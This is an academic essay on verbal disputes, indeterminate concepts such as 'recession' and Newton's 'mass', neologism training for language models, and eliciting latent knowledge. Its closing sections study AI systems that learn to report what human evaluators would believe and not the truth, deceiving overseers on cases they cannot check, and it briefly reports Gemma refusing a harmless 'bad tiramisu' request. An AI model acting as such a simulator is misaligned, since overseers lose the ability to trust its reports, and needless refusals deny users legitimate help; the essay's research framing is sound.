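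Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may mean different things by "planet", or they may agree on what the word means and disagree about Pluto's orbit. A system therefore can't identify verbal disputes from a fixed list of sentences.

Chalmers presents the test as a rule of thumb with an important exception. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning that word would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but the disagreements could still be real. He thinks such exceptions are rare in English and involve only very basic concepts. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, also miss some kinds of verbal dispute in philosophy.

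### Arguing about what a word should mean

People sometimes argue about a word even when they know they agree on the facts. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, think this is often reasonable. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chili. One calls it spicy and the other says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, but if they settle on calling it spicy, they will probably stop adding chili peppers. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which each person uses a word in a certain way partly to persuade the other to do the same.

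They apply the same analysis to a sports radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast the horse was. The callers were arguing about whether "athlete" should cover animals, probably because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of praise.

On this analysis, both cooks say something true, given what each of them means by "spicy". A system with only one truth variable for "The chili is spicy" would have to count one of them as wrong. It could instead do as Davidson's interpreter does and attribute their disagreement to different meanings of "spicy" rather than different beliefs. That would make sense of what they said, but it wouldn't settle whether to add more chili.

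Two people can agree about what happens during waterboarding and still disagree about whether it is torture. One may be using a narrow definition from a 2002 US Justice Department document, which required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. Chalmers agrees that distinguishing two senses of "torture" doesn't end a dispute like this, because calling something torture affects how people and courts treat it. A system could count how many people use the word broadly, but the count wouldn't show how a law should use it.

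Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems right in at least some cases, since two officials could agree to call waterboarding torture and still disagree about whether to allow it. Plunkett and Sundell claim only that it is always worth considering whether a dispute about values is a negotiation over words. A system would have to consider this too, because the same exchange could be a disagreement about facts, words or values.

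### How much people's concepts vary

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to measure how often people attach different concepts to the same ordinary word. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about ten animals and the other half about ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians. For each pair, participants chose the one more similar to the target, deciding, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They saw every pair twice, and each time also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

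People gave the same answer both times for 88% of the pairs, so they weren't choosing at random. Marti and colleagues then sorted the people into groups using a statistical model that keeps the number of groups small, but adds one when inconsistency alone can't explain the differences in people's answers. They treated each group as having its own concept.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
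| Concepts per word, from similarity judgments | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
| Concepts per word, from yes-or-no questions about features | 6 to 11 | 6 to 16 |
| Chance that two random people share a concept | About 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

The second row comes from a follow-up experiment by the same team, in which 1,000 new participants answered questions such as whether a finch is smart. The task was very different, but the numbers were similar. The team also applied a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and estimated that some words have 50 or more concepts in the wider population.

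The chance that two people share a concept is more informative than the number of concepts, since some concepts may be very rare. If the chance is 70%, at least 70% of people must have the same concept. If it is 13%, there is as much variety as with about eight equally common concepts.

People were mostly unaware of this variation. They guessed on average that about two-thirds of the others would agree with them, whether the actual share was almost zero or as high as 80%. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority.

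Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call exactly the same birds finches, so these results don't show that "finch" has ten readings of the kind that would trouble a truth-inferring system. In the follow-up experiment, most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of this variation could come from the adjectives rather than the nouns. The overconfidence is a more direct problem, because someone who asks a system whether a politician is a moderate will probably assume that everyone means the same thing by "moderate", and so won't explain what they mean.

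### Was the United States in recession in 2022?

By a common rule of thumb, an economy is in recession when its inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP) falls for two quarters in a row. American economists traditionally leave the decision to a committee of academics at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization. The committee looks for a significant decline in economic activity that affects much of the economy and lasts more than a few months. It considers employment, income, spending and industrial production, not just GDP.

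The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, first estimated that GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.9% in the second quarter of 2022, after falling by 1.6% in the first. FloorDaily's *Q2 GDP Revised Upward Slightly in Second Estimate* (2022) reports that BEA revised the second-quarter fall to 0.6% a month later. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits (Revised)* (2022) still showed a fall in both quarters. BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) changed the second quarter from a fall to a rise of 0.3%. No other quarter from 2019 to 2023 changed direction, so the first quarter of 2022 remained negative.

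| Published | First quarter of 2022 | Second quarter of 2022 | Recession by the two-quarter rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | −1.6% | −0.9% | Yes |
| August and September 2022 | −1.6% | −0.6% | Yes |
| September 2024 | Negative | +0.3% | No |

The committee's approach didn't produce the same reversal. The Hill's *US economy shrunk at slower pace in second quarter, new estimate shows* reported in August 2022 that economists were cautious about the two-quarter rule because the labor market was strong. According to Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024), the broader data the committee uses did not indicate a recession that year.

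Suppose two people in August 2022 accepted all the published figures, but only one of them said the country was in recession. Without using that word, they could agree that GDP had fallen for two quarters and that the labor market was strong. Their dispute was verbal unless they also disagreed about something like whether unemployment was about to rise. We can call two quarters of falling GDP recession₁, and a significant, widespread and lasting decline in economic activity recession₂. The evidence at the time favored recession₁ but not recession₂.

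The 2024 revision then changed the answer for recession₁ to no. Both definitions now give the same answer, so someone asking about 2022 today doesn't need to choose between them. But the revision didn't show which definition is better, and the dispute could return the next time GDP falls slightly for two quarters while employment grows.

The factual part could also change again. The 2024 update revised quarterly growth for 2019 to 2023 by an average of 0.3 percentage points, up or down. Another downward revision of that size would bring growth in the second quarter of 2022 back to about zero.

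Evidence about how people use a word can also help choose a reading. Stars and Stripes (2024) noted that a US recession isn't official until the NBER's economists say it is. If most Americans defer to those economists, recession₂ is the better guess when an American asks without giving a definition. Axios describes the two-quarter rule as common internationally, so the better guess may differ for someone in another country.

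Which definition of "recession" people should use is a separate question. Some of the people arguing in 2022 were probably arguing about that, since voters may judge a government more harshly if they think it has presided over a recession. Data on GDP or on how people use the word are relevant to the choice but aren't enough to decide it.

### How Scientist AI would record contested claims

Bengio and colleagues anticipate the objection that sorting the training data means taking sides in philosophy. Non-cognitivists think moral sentences express attitudes and can't be true or false, but other philosophers disagree. The system's designers would seem to reject non-cognitivism if they included a truth variable for "Torture is wrong", and to accept it if they left the variable out.

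Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can record that a particular person said "torture is wrong". People who disagree about ethics can still agree about whether someone said this. Bengio and colleagues add that if contested claims have definite truth values, the system is no more guaranteed to find the moral truth than human scientists are. The guarantees in their argument for the system's accuracy apply only to determinate claims.

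Recording who said what is useful. The statement "BEA reported in August 2022 that GDP had fallen" is still true after the revision, but if someone had entered the fall itself as a verified fact, the training data would now contain an error.

But the reply works less well when the system has to explain the records and answer questions. Every claim that a communication act asserts needs a truth variable, so someone has to decide whether "Torture is wrong" asserts a claim. If it does, the system will estimate the probability that it is true; otherwise, users can't ask about it in factual syntax. The designers therefore have to take a position that they could avoid when only recording the statement. That choice is still open because the sorting step has no finished algorithm yet.

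Their treatment of "Red is the best color" shows how easily rewording a claim can introduce a philosophical position. Besides recording that Bengio said it, they offer a version about his preference. That is harmless for colors. But if we rewrote "Torture is wrong" the same way, it would become "This person disapproves of torture", which is a different claim. Philosophers who believe in moral truths would say it leaves out the main point.

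The records also don't specify what "torture" means. Someone who thinks waterboarding is torture and someone who thinks it isn't can both say that torture is wrong. Chalmers calls this a verbal agreement, because they agree on the sentence but disagree about what one of its words means. Scientist AI uses the same string of words for a claim and its truth variable, so both statements would bear on the same variable, even though one speaker may be condemning a practice that the other accepts.

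Users will usually want to know about the claim itself rather than who made it. Someone who asks whether a policy is fair won't be satisfied with a list of people who said it was. If the system could only report opinions on such questions, it wouldn't meet its designers' goal of doing more than describing what people say.

The design's own safety checks also depend on answers about contested matters. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a harmful event by too much. Bengio and colleagues' examples of harmful events include "severe" mental-health harm and actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. People could agree about everything the system did and still disagree about whether the reduction was meaningful. Bengio and colleagues say humans should decide what counts as harm, and that identifying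 the right harmful event is a very difficult question they don't resolve.

### Splitting a question into its readings

The best reply for Scientist AI is that a contested question can often become several determinate ones. "Was the United States in recession in 2022?" has no definite answer, at least on the figures available that year, until someone chooses a reading of "recession". Questions about recession₁ and recession₂ are much more definite, so the accuracy argument could apply to each of them. The system could then answer both, and the user could choose.

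| Question | What evidence can help settle | What still needs a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Was the US in recession in 2022? | Whether GDP fell twice, and how deep, widespread and lasting any decline was | Which definition to use, if they give different answers |
| Is waterboarding torture? | What it does to people, and which definitions cover it | Which definition a law should use |
| Is torture wrong? | Its effects, what people believe about it, and what a given moral principle implies | Which moral principles to accept |

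Parts of the design would suit this approach. The Explainer, which proposes statements relevant to a question, could perhaps also be trained to propose readings. Bengio and colleagues also want the posterior to cover several interpretations of harm, so that the guardrail can be cautious even when the right one is unknown.

Suppose that without an answer from the system, the probability of "severe harm" is 0.1% on either a narrow or a broad reading. Releasing the answer changes nothing on the narrow reading but raises the probability to 20% on the broad one. If the system gives the broad reading a probability of only 10%, the overall probability of harm after release is

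0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

The odds of harm are then about 21 times higher than without the answer, so a cautious guardrail would probably withhold it. But the guardrail would also withhold many answers that are harmless on the reading its designers intended.

Splitting a question only works if someone thinks of the relevant readings. Users often won't if they overestimate agreement as much as the people in Marti and colleagues' experiment did, so the system would have to point out the ambiguity without being asked. This is still easier than finding Quine's rival manuals, because the readings of "recession" are already in print and people can usually say which one they mean.

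The new questions may also contain disputed words, such as "significant" in the definition of recession₂. Chalmers proposes repeating the test on the new word. A builder could stop once the answer to someone's question was the same under every remaining reading, even if those readings still differed in other ways.

Moral questions are harder to split. We could call an act wrong₁ if it causes more suffering than it prevents, and wrong₂ if it violates someone's rights. But two people could agree that torturing a prisoner in an emergency would violate the prisoner's rights and prevent more suffering than it caused, and still disagree about whether it would be wrong. This may be an example of Chalmers's exception, where the words we have banned are the only ones that could express the disagreement.

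The system could still help people who disagree about torture by estimating its effects or working out what each person's principles imply. But the system's accuracy guarantee would give them no reason to trust its probability for "Torture is wrong" itself. If the system returned 0.97, they would need to know whether that number reflected anything more than how many of its sources condemn torture.

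## What happens when a concept is new or stretched beyond its old uses?

People who argue about "recession" can look up both definitions. A dispute is harder to settle when everyone has used a word the same way for centuries and then has to apply it to something new. For most of history, the woman who gave birth to a child was also the woman whose egg the child grew from, so nobody had to decide which of these made her the biological mother. Once doctors could transfer an egg from one woman to another, these could be two different women. Older statements about biological mothers fit both readings, so we can't use them to decide which woman the term applies to now.

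A truth-inferring system could learn a word from millions of consistent records and still have only its prior to favor one reading of the word in a new case.

### What did Newton mean by "mass"?

Hartry Field made the best-known argument about such words in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, begins with a simpler example, the meaning of "heavier than" before Newton. Nobody then distinguished an object's mass from its weight, the pull of gravity on it. On the Earth's surface the two are almost perfectly proportional, so either reading fits what people said. But a 3-kilogram rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 1-kilogram rock on Earth and only half the weight. Field thinks there is no fact about which rock is heavier in the old sense. He is also reluctant to say that "heavier than" stood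 for nothing, because people surely said something true when they called one stone heavier than another.

Newton separated mass from weight, and Einstein's theory of relativity then divided mass again. An object's rest mass is the same at every speed. Its relativistic mass, which is its momentum divided by its velocity, grows as it speeds up:

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light.

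| Speed | How far relativistic mass exceeds rest mass |
|---|---|
| 300 meters per second, about as fast as an airliner | 5 parts in 10 trillion |
| 30 kilometers per second, the Earth's speed around the Sun | 5 parts in a billion |
| 0.8 of the speed of light | 67% (a factor of 1.67) |

Newton had no evidence that could separate these two readings of "mass". The pendulum experiments he described in the *Principia* could detect a difference of one part in a thousand, which is about 200,000 times too coarse to notice the effect even at the Earth's orbital speed. But physicists now work with particles that move at nearly the speed of light, for which the two readings give very different masses.

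Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" did not determinately refer to either relativistic mass or rest mass. It partially referred to both, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view. This comes closer than anything Quine offered to a real example of indeterminacy changing the answer to a true-or-false question. It is still much milder than two rival translations of a whole language, because the readings differ over one word and anyone who knows relativity can explain the difference in a sentence.

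### True on one reading only

Field called this relation partial denotation. He applied the rule Williams describes to sentences containing such a word, so a sentence is true or false only if it has that truth value on every admissible reading.

Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and that its mass doesn't depend on how fast it is moving. The physicist Matt Strassler notes that the momentum formula stays true in Einstein's theory if "mass" means relativistic mass. The formula is false if "mass" means rest mass. For example, a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at 0.8 of the speed of light has a momentum of 1.67 kilograms multiplied by its velocity. Newton's second claim, however, is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass.

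| Claim | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Field's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| A body's mass is the same at every speed | True | False | Neither |
| Both of the claims above are true | False | False | False |
| The Earth has more mass than the Moon | True | True | True |

In the third row, neither claim is false by itself, but no single reading makes them both true. The rule therefore still counts Newton's theory as a whole as false, which is an advantage. It also doesn't count some useful approximations as true, but this is easy to fix by stating the margin of error. For example, "At the speed of a cannonball, momentum is mass times velocity to within one part in a million" is true on both readings.

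As with the friend's "yawl", a single probability would hide the "neither". Suppose a system in 1910 is 90% sure that Einstein is right and otherwise believes Newton. If Newton is right, mass is a single quantity and the momentum formula is true. If Einstein is right, the formula's truth depends on how "mass" is read. A system that split the 90% equally between the two readings would report a probability of 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 that the formula is true.

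In his later paper, Field suggests that a person's degree of belief in a claim should be the probability that it is determinately true, and their degree of belief in its negation the probability that it is determinately false. The 1910 system would then assign a degree of belief of 0.1 to the formula and 0 to its negation. The remaining 0.9 is the probability that the question has no settled answer. Scientist AI approximates an ordinary posterior, in which the probabilities of a claim and its negation always add up to 1, so its builders would have to report this remainder separately.

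Field acknowledges that it is hard to decide which readings are admissible. If we count the correct reading plus any others for which there is no fact about whether they are correct, we explain indeterminacy in terms of itself. He thinks we can understand indeterminacy without reducing it to anything simpler, as we do with "not". Someone building a world model also needs a person to think of the readings, which for "mass" took more than two centuries after the *Principia*.

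### Did "mass" have one meaning all along?

In *Against Indeterminacy* (1977), John Earman and Arthur Fine disputed Field's conclusion, and many philosophers and physicists think Newton's "mass" meant rest mass. In *The Newtonian Limit*, Andrés Rivadulla argues that the word kept its reference when the theory changed, because mass in relativity is still a property of the object itself, with the same value for every observer. At low speeds, relativity's formulas also reduce to Newton's, with rest mass in place of Newton's mass. This is a good case for rest mass, but relativistic mass fits Newton's momentum formula exactly at every speed, so each candidate preserves some of Newton's beliefs and gives up others.

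Modern usage favors rest mass too. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov discusses a letter in which Einstein wrote that it is not proper to speak of the relativistic mass of a moving body, though physicists still argue about this. A system can use current usage to infer what a physicist who asks about mass today probably means, but that usage is much weaker evidence about what Newton meant.

Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, defends a single meaning in a different way. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5 grams. We conclude that there are ten coins despite the extra gram, because there can't be 10.2 coins. Norton thinks a word can likewise keep its meaning despite errors in the theory around it, if there is nothing else nearby for it to refer to. Newton's and Einstein's theories give the Moon masses that differ by a barely measurable amount,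 and Norton thinks this is close enough for both to be describing the same property.

Norton's argument works well against the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought the two theories were about different things. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn described how passages in old scientific texts make no sense to a modern reader, and he resisted dismissing them as mistakes. But the argument is less convincing against Field, because "mass" could also refer to a related quantity. Norton loosely describes mass as whatever measures a body's resistance to acceleration. At 0.8 of the speed of light, that resistance is about 4.6 times the rest mass if we push the body forward and 1.67 times if we push it sideways. Einstein's 1905 paper defined a separate mass for each direction, as Petkov mentions.

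A more general reply is that a word refers to whatever best fits its description. In *Putnam's Paradox*, the philosopher David Lewis uses the example of "Jack the Ripper", which might refer to whoever comes closest to having done everything we attribute to him. Lewis allowed that two candidates could fit equally well, so the disagreement with Field is partly about whether rest mass is clearly the best fit for "mass". In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) accepts that scientific definitions are imprecise but argues that this doesn't normally make the terms' reference indeterminate. If he is right, cases like "mass" are exceptions that an AI system would rarely encounter.

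Context could also settle the question one use at a time. Philip Kitcher proposed this for Joseph Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air". Priestley used it for oxygen because he believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, so the phrase fails to refer when it depends on his theory, but it may refer to oxygen when he is describing the gas in front of him. We could similarly say that Newton's "mass" meant relativistic mass when he was discussing momentum and rest mass elsewhere. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, points out a weakness in Kitcher's account. The beliefs that fix the reference are chosen by us with hindsight, not by Priestley and his contemporaries.

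Most of these replies rely on hindsight, which is a problem if we want to use them to build something. Even if "mass" always meant rest mass, nobody in 1700 could have said so, even with a system trained on everything written by then.

Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, tries to avoid depending on later theories by trusting a theory's terms when we can specify what they refer to within the range of conditions where the theory has proved accurate. Typical failures of reference occur outside that range. For "mass", we would trust the word at the speeds people had tested. A truth-inferring system could apply this by recording the conditions under which its evidence was gathered and lowering its confidence when a question goes far beyond them.

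This would have given a useful warning about applying "mass" at 0.8 of the speed of light. It would also have given many unnecessary warnings, because most limits of Newton's evidence never affected what "mass" meant. It would not have helped with "mother", where the question arose without any theory failing. People knew enough biology to say exactly what each woman had contributed, but they still had to decide what to call her.

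### Could the words we use now be unsettled too?

The philosopher Steve Leeds accepts that earlier scientists' words could be indeterminate but denies that ours can be. Field suspects that Leeds holds this view because he takes our own words at face value, so that "mass" simply refers to mass.

Field replies that the word "refers" can be unsettled in a matching way. If we interpret "mass" as rest mass, we also interpret "refers" so that "mass" refers to rest mass, and likewise for relativistic mass. The sentence "'mass' refers to mass" is then true on both readings, so its truth doesn't show that the reference of "mass" is settled. A system that took "mass" at face value in 1700 could have asserted that sentence with complete confidence.

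He also gives a current example. Physicists still use certain quantities from Einstein's theory of gravity, although they generally believe these make no physical sense at very small scales, and nobody yet knows what should replace them. The words for those quantities probably don't refer to anything in a straightforward way, but it would be odd to say they refer to nothing.

### Teaching a language model a new word

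Physicists dealt with "mass" by coining two new terms, and some AI researchers want to coin new words for communication between people and language models. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and models have different concepts even where we use one word for both. For example, researchers once found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the model's concept its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours.

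One method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. It trains on requests that contain the new word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

One new word stood for variety. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9 without using the word, it nearly always chose 5 or 7. Its first 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, whereas ten random guesses have a 69% chance. Adding the word to the request made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

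Hewitt and colleagues trained another word to mean a good response by Gemma's own standards, using pairs of answers that Gemma had scored high and low. When they used the word to ask for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused, replying that it could not provide unsafe recipes. A person would more likely expect a recipe for a bad tiramisu.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method on seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They trained each word on 2,100 examples, then measured how much of the difference between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers the word reproduced on new questions. The average was 92%. Six words scored between 95% and 105%, and the word for long answers scored 36%.

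They also asked Gemma what the words meant, although it had never seen a definition of them. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in a request. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, reproduced 83% of the difference on average, while the best single-word synonyms reproduced 39%.

Some synonyms would puzzle a person, such as "lack", which Gemma produced for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also made a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much briefer. English speakers don't use "lack" this way, so a builder relying on plain English would not have predicted this effect.

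The word for wrong answers shows that a description can score well and still leave the word's meaning ambiguous. The compiled description was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, to reply with a random word or string of characters, and to cut answers short. It reproduced 127% of the difference, more than the word itself did. But a fluent, detailed and false answer would fit the intended concept and not the description. If most of the test answers were both wrong and unhelpful, we can't tell from a high score which of the two the word had come to mean.

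Later work found similar gaps between using a new word and understanding it. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that new words controlled a model's behavior better than a standard fine-tuning method did on the same data. But when they asked the model to explain a new word, it sometimes made up more new words. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared trained words with plain English labels for traits such as recklessness. On models not yet fine-tuned, the English label raised the odds of a reckless answer over its alternative by a factor of about 55 to a million. The trained word raised them by a factor of two to five on Qwen and not at all on Gemma.

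### Where a new word stops applying

The best test of how a learner understands a new word is a case unlike the examples used to teach it. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) compared how adults and artificial learners extend an invented word to new pictures. After the same broad teaching, two of the artificial learners each accepted 10 of 12 new pictures from the kind of thing they had been taught about, though they disagreed on four of the 12. When words were paired with pictures of other kinds of thing, one learner accepted none of the 48 pairings and the other accepted 20.

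A builder who looked only at the 10 out of 12 would have thought the learners equally good. The adults' answers were consistent with their working out how widely the teacher meant the word to apply, which the pictures alone don't show. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) describes a related test in which researchers give an unfamiliar object a made-up name and then gradually change the object. A similar test could show where a truth-inferring system's use of a word starts to differ from people's, but only for the features that someone thought to vary.

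A definition can cover cases that no example covers. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis argued that scientists can define the new terms of a theory using words they already understand. "Relativistic mass" means momentum divided by velocity, so anyone who understands "momentum" and "velocity" can apply it at speeds nobody has tested. In this respect the new term is clearer than "mass". Newton defined mass as the product of density and volume, which helps only if we can say what density is without mentioning mass.

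The same dependence on older words limits what a model can learn from definitions. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes training new words only on written definitions, again with the rest of the model frozen. If the model had learned the wrong meaning for a word in the definitions, the new word's meaning could be wrong too.

It is an old puzzle how anyone could use existing words to arrive at a concept those words can't express. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested this with the number zero, using models that had learned arithmetic only with positive digits. Models that had also learned language still needed examples involving zero, but only about half as many to reach the same accuracy.

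Even a good definition may become unclear. Field points out that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss. If they ever have to divide momentum into two quantities, "relativistic mass" will become unclear just as "mass" did, and everything written using the term until then will fit both readings.

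## What happens when the system knows more than the people it learned from?

Once doctors could transfer an egg from one woman to another, people knew what each woman had contributed and only had to decide which one to call the mother. In other cases, the question can be clear and an AI can have the information to answer it, but the people asking can't check its answer. A truth-inferring system would be most valuable for these questions, but people can only test it on answers they can check. Those answers may not show whether it has learned to report the facts or to report what people would conclude about them.

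### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization. An AI runs a vault that protects a diamond, because the vault has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate. The AI uses a predictive model to forecast what the security camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

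Some videos look good even though the diamond is gone. Someone may have swapped it for a convincing fake, or put a screen in front of the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the model must somehow reflect the swap or the screen in its internal calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a system to report information like this, which it has and people lack.

An obvious approach is to attach a second output to the model, called a reporter, which uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Trainers reward it for correct answers in situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training.

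- A direct translator works out the answer from the model's internal state. If the model tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the room.
- A human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
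|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | The diamond | "It's in the room" | "It's in the room" |
| The robber takes the diamond openly | An empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | "It's gone" | "It's in the room" |

The training data can't include correct answers for the last row, because people would get those cases wrong. The reporters give identical answers on the first two rows, so their likelihoods tie again. Mistakes by the trainers make this worse, because if someone labels a fake as the real diamond, only the human simulator matches that label.

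Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model has the information to tell that it is wrong. They chose this definition to exclude borderline cases and philosophical puzzles, so the problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the meaning of every word in the question.

### Why better data and simpler reporters may not help

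One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the videos truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A viewer who thinks of only three others will miss the attack, so a reporter that simulates this viewer will give a wrong answer in training. A reporter that simulates someone patient enough to check all 100 will answer correctly, but it will still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

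A model could know more physics than even people taught by the best AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues point out that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than working out an explanation that people can follow.

A preference for short descriptions, which made strange readings of "lower" improbable, could favor the wrong reporter here. The human simulator needs a description of how people reason, and the length of that description doesn't depend on the predictive model. The direct translator needs a dictionary between the model's variables and human concepts, and that dictionary may get longer as the model becomes larger and less like us. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose it takes 10 million bits to describe human reasoning. The direct translator would then be the simpler reporter if its dictionary took 1 million bits, but not if it took 50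 million.

Rewarding quick answers has a similar weakness. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. A reporter could save time by answering "It's in the room" once it is clear that people will believe this, without determining whether the theft happens.

Checking that the reporter depends on the model's internal state doesn't solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the internal state only as a source of random numbers, to pick a story from those a person would find plausible given the video. Its answers change with the internal state but contain no information about what the state represents.

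These counterexamples come from a deliberately pessimistic method, in which a proposal fails if anyone can describe a possible case that defeats it. They don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues said it wasn't obvious which reporter training would find, and considered limits on computing time more promising than most other proposals. A direct translator could reuse calculations the model has already done, while a human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning from the beginning.

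### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the training environment as a diagram of variables that influence one another, including the system's answer and its reward. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can only reward answers about sunshine for matching what they infer from the other measurements, not for being true.

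In their terms, a system is honest if it gives the answer that its own model of the world makes most probable. An evaluation simulator gives the answer that its evaluator would consider most probable. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

Informally, the theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training procedure does not distinguish among systems that earn the highest possible reward in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

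For the proof, let d be the system's answer, e the evaluator's best guess, and y the most probable answer given the system's evidence.

1. Compare two goals. One pays 1 when d = y and the other pays 1 when d = e. Both pay 0 otherwise.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so e = y in every training situation. The same answers therefore earn the highest reward under both goals.
3. Consider a capable system that aims for d = e everywhere. It earns full marks in training, so the procedure may produce it.
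4. In some situation outside training, e ≠ y. The system gives the answer e, which earns 0 under the goal of matching y.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. The code is simple enough that the engineer gets every label right. Later, the system receives code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. An honest system that detects the flaw calls the code incorrect, while an evaluation simulator calls it correct.

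The theorem depends mostly on the condition that the procedure accepts any system with full marks. A procedure that can't distinguish two systems might produce either one, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of getting the bad one. A procedure with a further preference, such as for simplicity, could avoid this result if that preference favored honesty. Someone would have to show that it does, and the vault example gives reasons to doubt it.

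The theorem also covers only feedback based on the system's behavior. It doesn't rule out training on feedback based on the network's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using interpretability, the study of those workings, to provide it.

They prove a stronger result for evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Under some technical conditions, every system that earns the highest possible reward is then an evaluation simulator. Suppose a piece of code has a 10% chance of being correct, but also has the kind of flaw that the engineer usually overlooks, so there is a 90% chance that the engineer will call it correct. The system earns more on average by calling it correct. Random slips don't have this effect. If the engineer gives the wrong label 5% of the time for no particular reason, the chance of the label "correct" is

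0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

so the honest answer, "incorrect", still earns more.

The paper also shows that if a system is capable enough and has enough information to identify the answer, its honest answers about the world are exactly the true ones, again under technical conditions. Honesty would therefore be enough to get the truth from such a system, but the theorem is about how hard it is to be sure that the system is honest.

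Friedl and colleagues assume that developers and the system share the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They effectively assume that interpretation is already solved, but even then the system may learn to give the wrong answers. They acknowledge that without this assumption it may not even be clear what an honest answer would be, because the question might not correspond to anything in the system's model.

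### Does the theorem apply to Scientist AI?

Friedl and colleagues call their systems agents, but they say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. They cite a 2025 description of that design. Ward also worked on the 2026 version.

In that version, unlike with the vault's reporter, nobody marks the Predictor's answers one by one. Instead, the training objective has a single best solution, the Predictor that matches the posterior on every query, including queries about things nobody has observed. Bengio and colleagues make this uniqueness a formal requirement. If builders could construct such an objective and optimize it perfectly, the procedure would not rate an honest Predictor and an evaluation simulator equally, so the theorem's condition wouldn't hold.

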